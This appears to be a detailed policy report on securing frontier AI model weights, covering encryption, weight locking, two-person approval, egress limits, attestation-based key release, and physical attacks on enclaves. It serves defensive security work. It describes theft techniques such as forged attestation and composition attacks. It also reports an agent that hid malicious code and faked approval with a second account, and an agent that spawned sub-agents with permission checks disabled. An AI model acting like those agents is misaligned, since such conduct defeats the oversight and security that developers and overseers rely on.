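Neither method can serve a frontier model today. Even after another hundredfold speed-up, Cachemir would generate only about one token a second, on a model less than a hundredth the size of the largest public ones. Secure enclaves add far less overhead, which *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) puts at less than 7%, but their users have to trust the hardware.

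### Using shares only for the journey

Speed matters much less during a transfer, because nobody needs to run the model then. Homomorphic encryption therefore has no advantage over ordinary encryption, but additive shares might. The source could split a 2 TB file of weights into two 2 TB files that each look random, and send them by separate couriers. There would be no 32-byte key for anyone to memorise or leak. A thief with one file would have to copy all of the other, which egress limits are good at stopping.

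For this to work, the random file has to be truly random along its whole length. If a program generates it from a short seed, the seed is effectively a key, and anyone who records it can rebuild the weights once they have the other file. The source also has to ship and guard twice as much data, and destroy any spare copies of the shares. When the recipient adds the files together, the operator of that machine gets a readable copy, just as with a split key.

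Before the source gives up its veto, the source and recipient could use multiparty computation to run a short joint test, each keeping one share, so that the recipient would know the model worked. At PUMA's projected speed for 405 billion weights, generating 20 tokens would take about two days, which might be tolerable for a single planned transfer. But nobody has shown that this works at anything like that size, and comparing the files' checksums would catch most packing errors with much less computation.

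### Models that only work with a key

Some researchers have tried to lock the model itself. A developer could ship the model with a program that checks for the owner's permission before each run, but Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming "Open AI"*, point out that anyone with the file can often find the check and remove it, much as someone could wire around an early PAL. Their practical version instead plants secret responses in each copy, so that the owner can recognise unauthorised use and take the responsible user's deposit. This may deter paying customers but not thieves, who haven't left a deposit.

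*Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes AdaLoc, a method that puts the lock in the model's weights. AdaLoc ranks the neurons in each layer by the total size of their weights and sets the weights of the top 5% to zero. The removed values are the key, and putting them back restores the model. The owner limits all later updates to these weights, so the rest of the model never changes and the lock survives the updates.

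The lock worked well in the team's tests on image and text classifiers. One image model scored 89% with the key and 1% without it, the same as guessing among 100 categories. Three earlier locking methods still let unauthorised users score between 76% and 93% after updates for new tasks.

Wang and colleagues then gave an attacker the locked model and up to 20% of the training data, and let the attacker retrain it:

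| Test | With the key | After the attack | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing, 10 categories) | 92.6% | 28.3% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 (objects, 10 categories) | 91.3% | 26.6% | 10% |
| CIFAR-100 (objects, 100 categories) | 88.9% | 6.1% | 1% |

The team tested a fairly limited set of attacks. For others, such as training a new model to imitate the old one, they relied on an analysis of one of the earlier locks. They did not test attacks that exploit the rule for choosing the key, or any models that generate text. They cite an estimate that reconstructing missing weights could take a supercomputer millions of years, but a thief only needs values that work about as well as the originals.

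An insider at an AI company might have all the training data, as Martic and colleagues assumed in their experiments. They expected a model with some weights missing from every layer to be easy to complete, because networks can learn to cope with random gaps. AdaLoc also leaves gaps in every layer, but it selects the most important weights instead of random ones, so that argument may not apply. It would be unwise to rely on AdaLoc against the model's own developers until someone tries to complete a large language model locked this way, using the full training data.

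A key-locked frontier model would run at full speed once someone restored the missing weights, but that person would then have the whole model. Wang and colleagues suggest keeping the key in a secure enclave, which makes the enclave the main protection. They leave splitting the key among several holders to future work. During a transfer, the lock would be weaker than ordinary encryption, since a thief would get 95% of the weights in readable form. Its one advantage is the size of the key, which for a model with a trillion weights would be about 100 GB and would take nearly 29 years to transfer out at RAND's example limit of 400 kilobytes an hour.

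## 2023 to 2026: two-person approval inside AI companies

Nobody can yet run a frontier model at a useful speed with its weights encrypted or split, so developers have to control who can access the readable copy. They have adopted the two-person rule mainly as dual authorization, in which software gives one employee access to the weights only after a second employee approves.

### Asking a colleague for access

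In *Frontier Model Security* (July 2023), the AI company Anthropic called for "two-party control" of every system used to develop, train, host or deploy frontier models. It compared the idea to vaults that need two keys and to the second reviews common in food production, medicine and finance. Under this design, nobody has standing access to critical systems. An employee who needs access gives a colleague a business reason, and the colleague grants access for a limited time. Anthropic thought that even small AI companies could do this, and suggested that governments require it of the AI companies and cloud providers they buy from.

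Anthropic was still building its own version. The policy history that Anthropic (2026) keeps online includes a non-binding plan from October 2024 to remove "persistent, high-privilege access to model weights". By May 2025, when the company released Claude Opus 4, the system was running. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it works like this:

1. An employee who needs the weights logs in with a physical security key.
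2. The employee gives a justification.
3. A second person authorises the request when it is made.
4. The permission expires automatically after a limited period.

Removing standing access is probably the most useful part. If 20 engineers can open the weights at any time, a hacker needs to take over only one of their accounts. If access expires, most of those accounts are useless to the hacker on most days, and security staff can check each new request.

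The approver does less than the second member of an Air Force team, who has to watch the work and recognise a wrong step. A colleague who approves a request can go back to other work while the requester acts alone, and copying 2 TB over a 10-gigabit connection inside a data centre takes only about 27 minutes. Approval therefore protects better against a stolen account or an employee with no work-related reason to access the weights than against an engineer who has a good reason to open them.

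OpenAI has described a similar system. In a June 2024 post about securing its research infrastructure, it wrote that access to storage holding model weights needs approval from more than one party and expires unless renewed. Google DeepMind's first *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, included a security level at which nobody outside the core research team could access the weights unilaterally, with case-by-case exceptions. That restriction would not cover the core team, which includes many of the people best placed to copy the weights. None of these documents includes figures on how many requests approvers receive or how often they refuse one, so it is hard for outsiders to judge how much protection the second person adds.

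### Eighteen days to steal a model

Anthropic introduced egress limits, which cap the rate at which data can leave a system, alongside two-party approval. When it announced the new safeguards, Anthropic called most of them established practice at security-conscious companies but considered the egress limits more specific to protecting weights. The limits slow theft because weight files are so large. If a company caps outbound traffic from the systems that hold a 2 TB model at 10 megabits per second, sending the file's 16 trillion bits takes 1.6 million seconds, or about 18.5 days.

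A careful thief would use only part of the connection's capacity, to avoid standing out from ordinary traffic. The table also includes a 200 GB file to allow for RAND's tenfold safety margin.

| What the thief sends | Using the whole connection | Using 1% of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 TB of weights | 18.5 days | 5 years |
| 200 GB of weights | 44 hours | 6 months |
| A 32-byte key | 0.00003 seconds | 0.003 seconds |

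The cap protects against two employees who conspire, which two-person approval can't do because the system grants access to the weights once both have agreed to a request. With the cap, the transfer would still take them days or weeks, which gives security staff a chance to notice and cut the connection.

This works only if the pair can't raise the cap themselves. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft from a non-profit task force that includes security staff from AI companies, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) want hardware to enforce the cap. They would set it low enough that a theft would take unacceptably long even if nobody noticed. In May 2025, Anthropic called its own limits "preliminary" and expected to reach the point "over time" where it would be very difficult for a thief to get the weights out before being detected.

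At roughly four bytes per token, a cap of 10 megabits per second allows about 300,000 tokens a second, which is plenty for a research team but probably too little for a popular chatbot. Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving capacity by removing the model's intermediate reasoning before sending an answer, or by processing results next to the model and sending only a summary. They acknowledge that a cap fails if the legitimate output isn't much smaller than the model.

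The number of exits also affects how long a theft takes. If a company runs copies of the same model at ten sites, each with its own 10-megabit cap, a thief with access to all ten can copy a different tenth of the file from each and finish in less than two days.

A legitimate transfer needs an exception to the cap on network traffic, since sending 2 TB under the cap would block all other traffic for 18.5 days. The draft SL5 standard puts large transfers on encrypted drives instead of raising the cap. This is sensible, but the cap then no longer constrains the people packing the weights. If two of them conspire, the company has to rely on other controls, such as a third person who checks what they have packed.

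### The people Anthropic's standard leaves out

Anthropic does not promise that its controls will stop the employees who use them. The ASL-3 security standard in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks, is meant to make model weights "highly protected" against most attackers, including criminal hackers and corporate spies. Until 14 May 2025, the only insiders the standard explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised" ones. Anthropic then amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a state had compromised them.

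Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider as someone who has persistent access to systems that process model weights or can request time-limited access to them. A basic insider has no such access and cannot request it. Anyone who can request access under the two-party system therefore counts as sophisticated, regardless of hacking skill. The standard covers attempted theft by a recruiter but not by an engineer whose job is to prepare the weights for a transfer. The engineer still needs a colleague's approval, which probably makes theft harder, but Anthropic does not commit to this being enough to prevent it.

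The exclusion led to a public argument about whether it also covers staff at other companies. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Habryka (2025), who runs the online forum LessWrong, pointed out that Anthropic sends Claude's weights to many data centres run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. He argued that a corporate espionage team at one of these companies could extract the weights if a senior executive backed it. The team would have physical access to the machines, and could alter the access logs or divert a new copy to its own machine. Since Anthropic's policy promised protection against such teams, Habryka concluded that the company was probably breaking it.

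Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections everywhere it deployed models, including the cloud, without exception. He could not discuss particular partners. According to Habryka, Clinton then added by email that the May exclusion dealt with the concern. Holden Karnofsky, also at Anthropic, agreed that the scenario was out of scope. He cited a US government definition of insider threats to support counting outside staff with authorised access as insiders. He doubted that cloud companies had teams for stealing from their partners. Given what models could do at the time, he worried mainly about terrorists acting alone or in small groups.

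Habryka objected that few readers would take "insider" to include another company's executives. He estimated that Anthropic's reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the standard, whereas he and others had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky replied that he had been thinking of people with authorised access to the weights, and did not believe that thousands of partners' staff had it. He wasn't sure why the footnote referred to access to "systems" instead.

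That answer excludes fewer people but brings back the original problem. A data-centre technician who can reach the machine but has no permission to open the weights would no longer count as a sophisticated insider, so the standard would have to protect against them. Karnofsky guessed that such people would find it quite difficult to extract the weights, while Habryka guessed that a team with an executive's support could do it, but both were uncertain and offered little evidence.

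Habryka's reading fits the wording better, since the policy lists "internal employees" and corporate espionage teams as separate groups. But he estimated only about a 6% chance that, over the next year, any of the three companies would think an attempted theft worth the risk, and he compared the scandal it would cause to the one over Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. Karnofsky said he would push for clearer wording in the next version of the policy. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report still defined sophisticated insiders by their access to systems.

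Anthropic's approval system controls only the requests that go through it, and a technician at a cloud provider's server doesn't have to make one. Anthropic requires its partners to have equivalent protections, including measures against insiders and approval of access to deployed models. But if staff at either company can reach a readable copy without the other's agreement, the arrangement is the opposite of dual-key custody, and a thief can target whichever company is easier to corrupt. The same would be true if a developer gave its weights to a government facility and kept a copy.

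### What Anthropic reported in 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists ten notable controls on weights. A second employee must approve requests for access to weights and other sensitive resources. Egress limits make stealing several terabytes "more time-consuming and detectable", a weaker claim than Anthropic had hoped to make eventually. Some other controls restrict what an approved user can do. One blocks anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside the company's perimeter, and another rejects sensitive operations from unapproved network locations. Privileged cloud users must also log in again every hour.

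These controls partly make up for the approver not watching, because an engineer with permission to open the weights can't simply copy them to a personal cloud account. Anthropic still kept sophisticated insiders out of scope, and wrote that defending against them would take more investment in security than it had yet made.

A second risk report followed in August. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a review on a cybersecurity blog, found the same ten controls in it, but Anthropic's caveats on six of them were redacted. The public version does not identify the six, so outsiders can't tell whether two-party approval is one of them. Redaction is a reasonable way to avoid helping thieves, but a government or company should ask to see the caveats before sharing custody of weights with Anthropic.

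The August report again left out sophisticated insiders, along with the most capable state hackers. Anthropic said no frontier developer could currently defend against them. It expected the problem to get harder as it used more computing from providers with varying security, and as other ways of extracting a model's abilities became more difficult, making weight theft more attractive.

Anthropic has also promised less about future security than it once did. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the February 2026 rewrite kept the ASL-3 protections as a commitment but turned RAND's Security Level 4, which is meant to defend against leading state hacking groups, into a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic argued that it would fall behind less careful competitors if it took on such costs alone.

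Anthropic's plans for insiders now focus on monitoring them, and two-party approval is not among the headline goals of the roadmap that Anthropic (2026) updated on 19 October. One goal is to have central records of all critical AI development by January 2027, with AI searching them for worrying behaviour by people or models. Another is to harden internal systems broadly by July 2027, and Anthropic has added the physical security of its own data centres to that goal.

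Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) shows that in February the company was considering two trials that would have dealt with insiders more directly. One was continuous vetting for staff in high-risk roles. In the other, everyone, including Anthropic's own researchers, would use models through a software interface instead of handling the raw weights. In April the company chose two other projects. The interface idea seems particularly promising, because researchers who don't need the weights won't have to request approval to open them, and the few requests that remain are easier to examine.

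### The draft SL5 rules on people

Thiergart and colleagues released the first draft of their standard in March 2026. They want AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, with defenses against an attacker who has the equivalent of 1,000 skilled people, years to spend and a budget of up to $1 billion. Such an attacker can afford to bribe or plant an employee, so the draft includes detailed rules on people as well as machines. It also treats misaligned or compromised AI models as insider threats, but does not yet include measures specific to them.

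Every job gets one of five sensitivity levels, from ordinary corporate access (SenL-1) to custodian of the weights (SenL-5). The requirements build up as follows:

| Level | Background checks | Obligations added |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | A disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances | Confidentiality agreement and consent to monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Same form | Reporting foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
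| SenL-4 | Adds verified interviews with the employee and referees | Notice of travel; acknowledging dual authorization |
| SenL-5 | Same as SenL-4 | Custodian procedures; restrictions after leaving the company |

Companies would repeat the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. The draft requires two people, at least one of them a SenL-5 custodian, to authorize operations on weights. Companies decide which other commands need dual authorization, with emphasis on those that involve protected models or their keys.

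The draft also requires two authorised people to be present in the protected areas ("Red Zones") at all times, which is closer to the original nuclear rule. SenL-5 staff may enter without an escort, but everyone else, including SenL-4 employees and suppliers, needs a SenL-5 escort throughout. The company logs what escorted people do. Visitors and staff enter through a pair of interlocking doors, with sensors to stop anyone from following another person in.

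These areas can include offices as well as data centres, so the rule could be expensive. A company would need enough fully vetted people to cover every shift, plus escorts for repairs. Each extra custodian is also another person who could steal the weights, so a company should probably limit what each of them can do once inside.

Dual authorization can use either split knowledge, where each person holds a key share, or an approval workflow, where a program that can already open the weights does so after recording two approvals. The two methods may look the same to the people clicking "approve", but a hacker who takes over the workflow program can skip the approvals, while one who takes over a program that only collects key shares still has to wait for the holders to supply them. The draft accepts both methods.

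The second person's review is also more useful because the isolated systems that hold the weights ("Weight Enclaves") may run only code that the company has already tested and signed, and engineers may not program interactively there. A reviewer can therefore take the time to read a packing program before a transfer, which is easier than following a colleague's typing. The approval can then cover one program and one recipient's key, rather than general permission to "access the weights", which covers almost anything the engineer does next.

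Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is good enough. A company can interview referees, but it can't search intelligence files for a candidate's links to a foreign government. They suggest that companies may need classified contracts, information from the government or new legal powers. Government vetting would probably make it harder for foreign governments to recruit insiders. But if the company is transferring weights to the same government that does the vetting, officials could influence who holds the company's half of a joint veto by refusing or withdrawing a custodian's clearance.

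### Approving without looking

Approvers who almost never see a bad request tend to stop looking for one. Anthropic's February report describes this problem with its coding agent, which asks employees to approve certain commands before it runs them. The review seemed weak against even simple attempts to make a harmful command look relevant to the task. Anthropic thought this was probably because nearly all the commands were harmless, so users had grown less cautious. Most users had also set the tool to approve code changes and simple commands automatically.

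These employees were checking a machine's commands, and they may take a colleague's request to open model weights more seriously. But the incentives are similar. Suppose an approver gets 20 requests a day, or about 5,000 a year, and one of those 5,000 is an attempted theft. Spending five minutes on each request would take more than 400 hours a year, or ten working weeks, to catch one thief. Most people would start skimming long before that, especially if refusing a request meant delaying a friend.

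The approver also has little information for judging a request. The requester writes the justification, and a thief who also needs the weights for real work can give a true justification. It would help to check the request against a work schedule and to tell the approver exactly which files will be opened and where they will go. Companies could also test approvers with fake requests, much as they test staff with fake phishing emails, and measure how many are approved.

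Planned transfers are easier to check than daily work because there are few of them. Several people can reasonably spend an afternoon checking one request with a known date, recipient and expected file size. But if the engineers who make the transfer also have everyday access to the weights, one of them can steal the weights through a routine request instead.

### Changing the approval system

One person with two accounts can give both approvals. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute tested AI agents that had live internet access and no longer had their usual safeguards. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, one agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project by hiding it in a genuine bug fix, then used a second account it controlled to make the change look approved. A human hacker with two stolen accounts could make a request for weights look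 approved in the same way. Anthropic requires physical security keys, which make this harder because stolen passwords alone aren't enough.

Administrators may not need a second account at all, because they maintain the approval program, decide who can approve requests and fix the system when it breaks. An administrator could add an accomplice to the list of approvers, lengthen the time before access expires, or bypass the program and open the storage directly. Unless these actions also require a second person, one administrator can get access to the weights alone.

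Anthropic has tried to close this gap by protecting the code. In 2025 it required extra reviews of some changes to the repositories that contain weights and security infrastructure. Engineers must sign their changes cryptographically, and specific teams are responsible for the most critical parts. Claude helps review routine changes, mainly in less sensitive files. These measures extend the two-person rule from the weights to the code that protects them, but they have the same weakness, since a reviewer who sees hundreds of harmless changes may approve a bad one without checking it carefully.

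Exceptions to controls can do as much damage as malicious changes. In May 2025 Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its remaining tasks. The August report, as the same blog describes it, includes a case in which an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused the agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off, and Anthropic's monitoring did not cover these new agents. The company found out only because one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes the deletion was a mistake, and has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the bypass.

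A company can require two people to approve changes to the approval system, and two more to approve changes to that requirement, but eventually it reaches an account or machine that one administrator controls. Split knowledge, in which different people hold shares of the decryption key, protects stored weights better because an administrator who rewrites the approval program still cannot decrypt the file without someone else's share. It offers much less protection for a model in daily use, whose weights are already decrypted.

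## 2025 and 2026: releasing the key only to approved hardware

Two-person approval governs a company's own employees, so it gives a developer no control over what a recipient does with the weights. In a newer approach, the developer sends the weights encrypted, and a key service releases the key only to a secure enclave in the recipient's machines, after the enclave has supplied attestation, which is signed evidence of what it is running.

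This design is the closest equivalent to a permissive action link (PAL) for weights. Without the key, the recipient can hold the file for years and still be unable to use it, whoever is in charge of the site. The design goes further than a PAL in that no custodian needs to learn the code, because the key passes from one machine to another. The recipient can then run the model without anyone there having a readable copy. These protections depend on the chip's evidence being genuine.

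### How attestation works

Attestation starts in the factory, where the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each processor, and the processor derives a private signing key from them (Trask, Messing and colleagues, *Double Blind Evals*, 2026). The manufacturer publishes certificates for the matching public keys, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

When the machine starts, each layer of software calculates a hash of the next layer before handing over control. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the original changes. The chip signs these hashes, known as measurements. If an administrator slips a modified operating system underneath an approved program, the measurements change even though the program is the same.

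A measurement is a long number that is useful only to someone who knows which software produces it. If the developer publishes the source code and builds it in a repeatable way, anyone can rebuild it and get the same measurement. One honest person who gets a different number can expose a substitution. The lowest layers, such as the processor's microcode, are closed source, so users have to trust the manufacturer for those.

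The chip also encrypts everything the enclave keeps in memory, using a temporary key that it creates when the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops. An administrator who reads the memory from outside gets ciphertext. Trask and colleagues conclude that breaking these protections would take collusion between the machine's operator and the chip's manufacturer. It may be safe to assume they won't collude when the operator is a cloud company with a reputation to lose, but it is less safe when the operator is a government that can pressure the manufacturer.

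### The Weight Custody Manifest

The Weight Custody Manifest (WCM) is the most detailed public design for using attestation to guard weights. OPAQUE, a company that sells software for running AI inside enclaves, released it in September 2026 as an open draft specification with a software kit and a test suite. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes it as meant for developers whose customers insist on running a model on infrastructure they control, sometimes within their own country's borders. Once the weights leave, such a developer has a contract but no technical way to enforce it. Most enclave products protect a customer's data, whereas WCM "protects the model from the customer," according to Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer.

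The manifest is a document that identifies the weights, lists the measurements of approved serving software (the program that loads the model and answers requests), and states what hardware evidence the recipient must supply. Two parties sign it: the builder, who made the model, and a custodian, who operates the key service. Siddique describes the exchange in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, and with the details that Pogorelec adds it runs as follows:

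1. The serving software starts inside an enclave on the recipient's machine and asks the key service, called a broker, for a challenge. The broker replies with a new value that it will accept only once.
2. The enclave creates a temporary pair of transport keys, one public and one private.
3. The processor signs evidence that ties together the challenge, the measurement of the running software and the public transport key. If the policy requires it, the graphics processor (GPU) that will run the model supplies evidence too.
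4. The broker checks the signatures, traces their certificates back to the manufacturers, and makes sure that nobody has revoked them. It also checks that the evidence is fresh and that the measurement is on the manifest's approved list.
5. If everything matches, the broker encrypts ("seals") the model's key with the public transport key. Only the enclave holding the private one can open it.
6. The enclave decrypts the weights and starts serving the model. It must renew its authorisation at set intervals. If the authorisation lapses, it has to stop serving and wipe the key.

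Each step blocks a particular trick:

| What a dishonest recipient might try | What prevents it |
|---|---|
| Sending evidence recorded on an earlier day | The single-use challenge |
| Forwarding evidence from someone else's approved machine | The sealed key, which opens only on the machine that supplied the evidence |
| Adding a function to the serving software that saves the weights | The approved list of measurements |
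| Writing a more lenient manifest and signing it with valid keys | The broker's own record of which manifest to trust |
| Carrying on after the builder has withdrawn permission | Renewal |

Renewal is the most interesting addition for a transfer, because it addresses a problem Simmons couldn't solve for unlocked weapons, which is how to revoke access. The builder may be able to withdraw a model after delivery, provided the readable copy has stayed inside the enclave. If authorisations last 24 hours, a recipient who loses permission can use the model for at most another day. A shorter interval gives the builder tighter control, but a brief fault at the broker would then shut the model down. A government relying on the model in an emergency would dislike that for the same reasons that generals disliked PALs.

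The serving software also has to carry out the lapse properly. Siddique notes that it needs a suitable time source, presumably because an operator who could slow the enclave's clock could delay the deadline. He adds that a key may still be in the machine's memory after the Python reference software marks it as wiped.

### Two signatures but one key

WCM is a form of dual-key custody because both the builder and the custodian sign the release policy. Neither can add a program to the approved list without the other's signature, so the custodian can't loosen the rules after taking delivery, and the builder can't introduce a version of the serving software that secretly monitors the customer.

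However, signing a policy together does not split the key. The custodian operates the broker, which needs the whole key to seal it. An administrator who can access the broker's key store or change its code could take the key without any enclave or attestation and decrypt the file on an ordinary computer, and both signatures would still be valid. If the custodian is also the customer, the builder's signature gives little protection against the customer's most senior administrators.

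The two parties could close this gap by XOR-splitting the model's key and running a broker each. Each broker would independently check the enclave's evidence and seal its share to the same enclave, the only place where the whole key would ever exist. The builder could then refuse its share at the next renewal. A thief inside either organisation would have to corrupt the other broker, the enclave or the approved software. The drawback is that a second service would have to be working whenever the model starts. That seems reasonable for a company handing weights to a government agency, although the agency may not accept a system that the company can switch off.

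Approved software can also expose the weights. A measurement identifies a program but does not establish that it is safe, and Siddique states that an approved application with an export function still has that function after it passes attestation. The function may have a legitimate purpose, since software for training a model further has to save the new weights somewhere. A recipient who only wants answers from the model can use a small serving program that reviewers have read line by line. One who wants to retrain the model or study its internals needs software with many more ways to get weights out, and the builder has to find them all before signing.

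### What OPAQUE has tested

The public test suite contains 91 cases at four levels (32, 37, 12 and 10). They cover signatures on manifests, decisions to release a key, custody while the model runs, and records of models derived from the original. The reference software passes all 91, but the cases use synthetic evidence, with invented certificates instead of the manufacturers' own, and omit the cryptographic checks on GPUs. Siddique calls the exercise a self-test, not an independent certification.

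The public demonstration similarly runs the broker and the serving software in a single ordinary program, with no enclave, no weights and a placeholder for the key. When Siddique gave it an approved measurement, the broker released the placeholder. He then gave it a different measurement, to represent modified software, and the broker withheld the placeholder because the measurement wasn't on the accepted list. This confirms that the rules work as intended on those two inputs, but it can't show whether a real chip would keep the key secret.

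OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on separate AMD and Intel servers hosted by Microsoft and Google. It reports that two independent builds of its software kit produced identical output across 5,948 files. Measurements are useful only if other people can reproduce them. These are the company's own results, from machines in well-run commercial data centres where nobody was trying to steal anything. Pogorelec points out that a builder would need to repeat the tests on the recipient's machines.

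### Trials in which both sides had to approve

Under WCM, both parties approve a policy once, whereas in a 2024 trial two organisations had to approve each computation. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, ran the trial with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). It dealt with model testing, where the evaluator wants to keep its questions from the developer, in case they are used to train the model, and the developer wants to keep its weights from the evaluator.

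Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe the set-up in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. Each side ran its own server and posted a mock version of its secret, so that the other side's researchers could write code without seeing the real one. One researcher wrote and submitted an evaluation. Both organisations then reviewed the code, checked the attestation of an enclave that combined an AMD processor with an H100 GPU in Microsoft's cloud, and signed their approval. The weights and the questions entered the enclave, over encrypted channels, only after both had signed. The enclave ran the code, sent the results to the researcher, and shut down.

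The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Moving the files, running the model and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest writing, reading and approving. Half an hour is trivial for a planned transfer, where the two sides might need to approve a handful of operations, but it would be unworkable for a laboratory that runs thousands of jobs a day.

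Neither side risked anything valuable, since the model was GPT-2, a public model from 2019, and the secret questions were five rows of a public biology dataset. OpenMined later acknowledged in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the trial had missed the central milestone of two organisations trusting the system with assets they needed to protect.

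On 27 August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* a second set of trials, in which outside evaluators tested a Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, without seeing its weights and without Google seeing their questions. The evaluators were Singapore's AI Safety Institute and AVERI, an AI auditing institute that used safety prompts no model had ever processed. As in 2024, code ran only after both sides had approved it, and the party that launched the enclave had no special power over it except to switch it off.

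The system also addresses the export function. Each side may black out parts of its code to protect trade secrets, and a program then checks that the hidden parts call only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out. This is promising for weight transfers because it lets a custodian approve a program without reading all of it. But Google didn't manage to use it fully. Gemini relies on Google's own software, and rewriting that with open-source components would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI accepted code it could not completely inspect.

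*Double Blind Evals* lists two further weaknesses. Outsiders can't reproduce the exact builds of the enclave's operating system, because the builds include private signing keys. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation, so evaluators had to trust Google. These weaknesses mainly put the evaluators' questions at risk. The weights were on a machine in Google's cloud throughout, so the trial is weak evidence that an enclave can protect weights on another organization's premises.

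Both trials were also small, each using a single H100. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 40 billion weights at two bytes each, so a 2-terabyte model needs at least 25 of them. In January, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) had called for significant efficiency improvements before such evaluations could work on frontier models. The teams put the enclave's own overhead at under 5%, so it probably isn't the obstacle. Spreading one model across many enclaves, with encrypted links between them, is harder. The 2024 team warned that even the timing of messages between GPUs might reveal something about the model. Google and OpenMined plan to work on such clusters next.

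### The attack with a $1,000 device

Enclaves are also vulnerable to physical attack, which is a worse problem than scale. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail (TEE stands for trusted execution environment, another name for an enclave). SecurityWeek reported that the attacker needs physical access to the machine. The attacker places a device between the processor and its memory to record the traffic. The Hacker News (2025) put the cost of the equipment, which uses ordinary electronic parts, at under $1,000, compared with about $170,000 in earlier research.

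Intel's and AMD's chips encrypt the traffic deterministically, so the same data written to the same place produces the same ciphertext each time. Someone who records enough traffic can recognise repeated values and work out secrets from them. The researchers extracted cryptographic keys from both companies' enclaves, including attestation keys from fully updated machines that still counted as trusted. Two other attacks on enclaves had appeared weeks earlier.

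A stolen attestation key is worse for a weight custodian than someone seeing one enclave's memory, because the thief can use the key to sign false evidence that an ordinary computer is an enclave running approved software. A broker following WCM's procedure would send a fresh challenge, receive a correctly signed answer, find that every check passed, and seal the model's key to a transport key that the thief controls. Pogorelec points out that a valid signature doesn't prove the signing key is still inside the chip. OPAQUE refers its users to the research on physical attacks and doesn't claim to have solved the problem.

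Requiring evidence from the GPU as well did not stop this attack, even though the GPU came from a second manufacturer. The researchers used the keys stolen from the processor to get around NVIDIA's GPU protection too, and ran AI workloads outside any enclave while appearing to run them inside one.

Intel and AMD did not plan to issue fixes, SC Media reported. Commercial chipmakers generally don't promise to resist physical attacks. That position is defensible when a customer rents a server from a large cloud company, because a stranger would have trouble getting near the machine. But it is hard to reconcile with how the technology is described to users. *TEE.fail*, the researchers' summary on Georgia Tech's website, begins with people uploading data to remote servers they don't control, and whoever controls a server can usually open its case. In a transfer to a government facility, the recipient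 controls the building, the guards and the machines, and can spend as long as it wants on a physical attack.

Revocation helps only if someone knows that a thief has copied a key. A builder has two better precautions, though neither is complete:

- The broker can accept evidence only from particular chips that the builder has registered in advance. Otherwise a thief can buy a server of an approved type, attack it at home, and use its key to impersonate the recipient.
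- People from both organisations can guard those chips, from the time the builder registers them until the recipient destroys them. Installing the device means opening the server, which a second person in the room would probably notice.

The second precaution applies the two-person rule to a server instead of a warhead. With hardware-bound release, the two people have to watch only the outside of a sealed machine rather than every command an engineer types. But they have to watch it for as long as the key is worth stealing, whereas a later PAL could disable a weapon when someone tampered with it, even if nobody was watching.

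### What current AI chips lack

AI accelerators, the GPUs and similar chips that do most of a model's computing, could in principle offer that kind of protection. In the draft SL5 standard, Thiergart and colleagues want weights to stay encrypted until they are inside the accelerator, so that the rest of the computer never handles a readable copy. The accelerator would keep its keys in a separate secure component, control which memory the host computer may read, and run only code with an approved signature. It would also detect tampering and might respond by erasing its secrets.

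The draft finds that current products fall short in several ways. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, rely on an enclave in the computer's main processor to isolate memory and verify code. TEE.fail shows that an attacker who breaks that enclave can undermine the GPU without touching it. The draft calls for accelerators that enforce these protections independently, even against an administrator with full control of the host.

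Physical protection has to cover the chip's computing cores and their memory as well as its key storage, because the weights are unencrypted while the chip computes with them. The links between accelerators need encryption in hardware, since a model spread over 25 or more chips constantly sends data between them. Each accelerator should also authenticate the others before exchanging data, without relying on the host to identify them. Someone with access to the factory could defeat all of these protections by building in a back door, so the draft extends tamper protection to design and manufacture and has companies test a sample of chips before accepting a delivery.

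Thiergart and colleagues also warn about composition attacks, in which a host combines operations that are harmless separately. Suppose one approved operation multiplies an input by a layer's weights, and another returns the result to the host. Models routinely do both. If the host supplies an input that is all zeros except for a single 1, the result is one column of the weights. By moving the 1 along, the host can read out a layer with 10,000 inputs in 10,000 steps. Attestation wouldn't reveal the theft, because the chip would be running exactly the software the builder had approved. An egress limit would slow the theft if it covered the host, but the host's administrator could also copy the results onto a drive.

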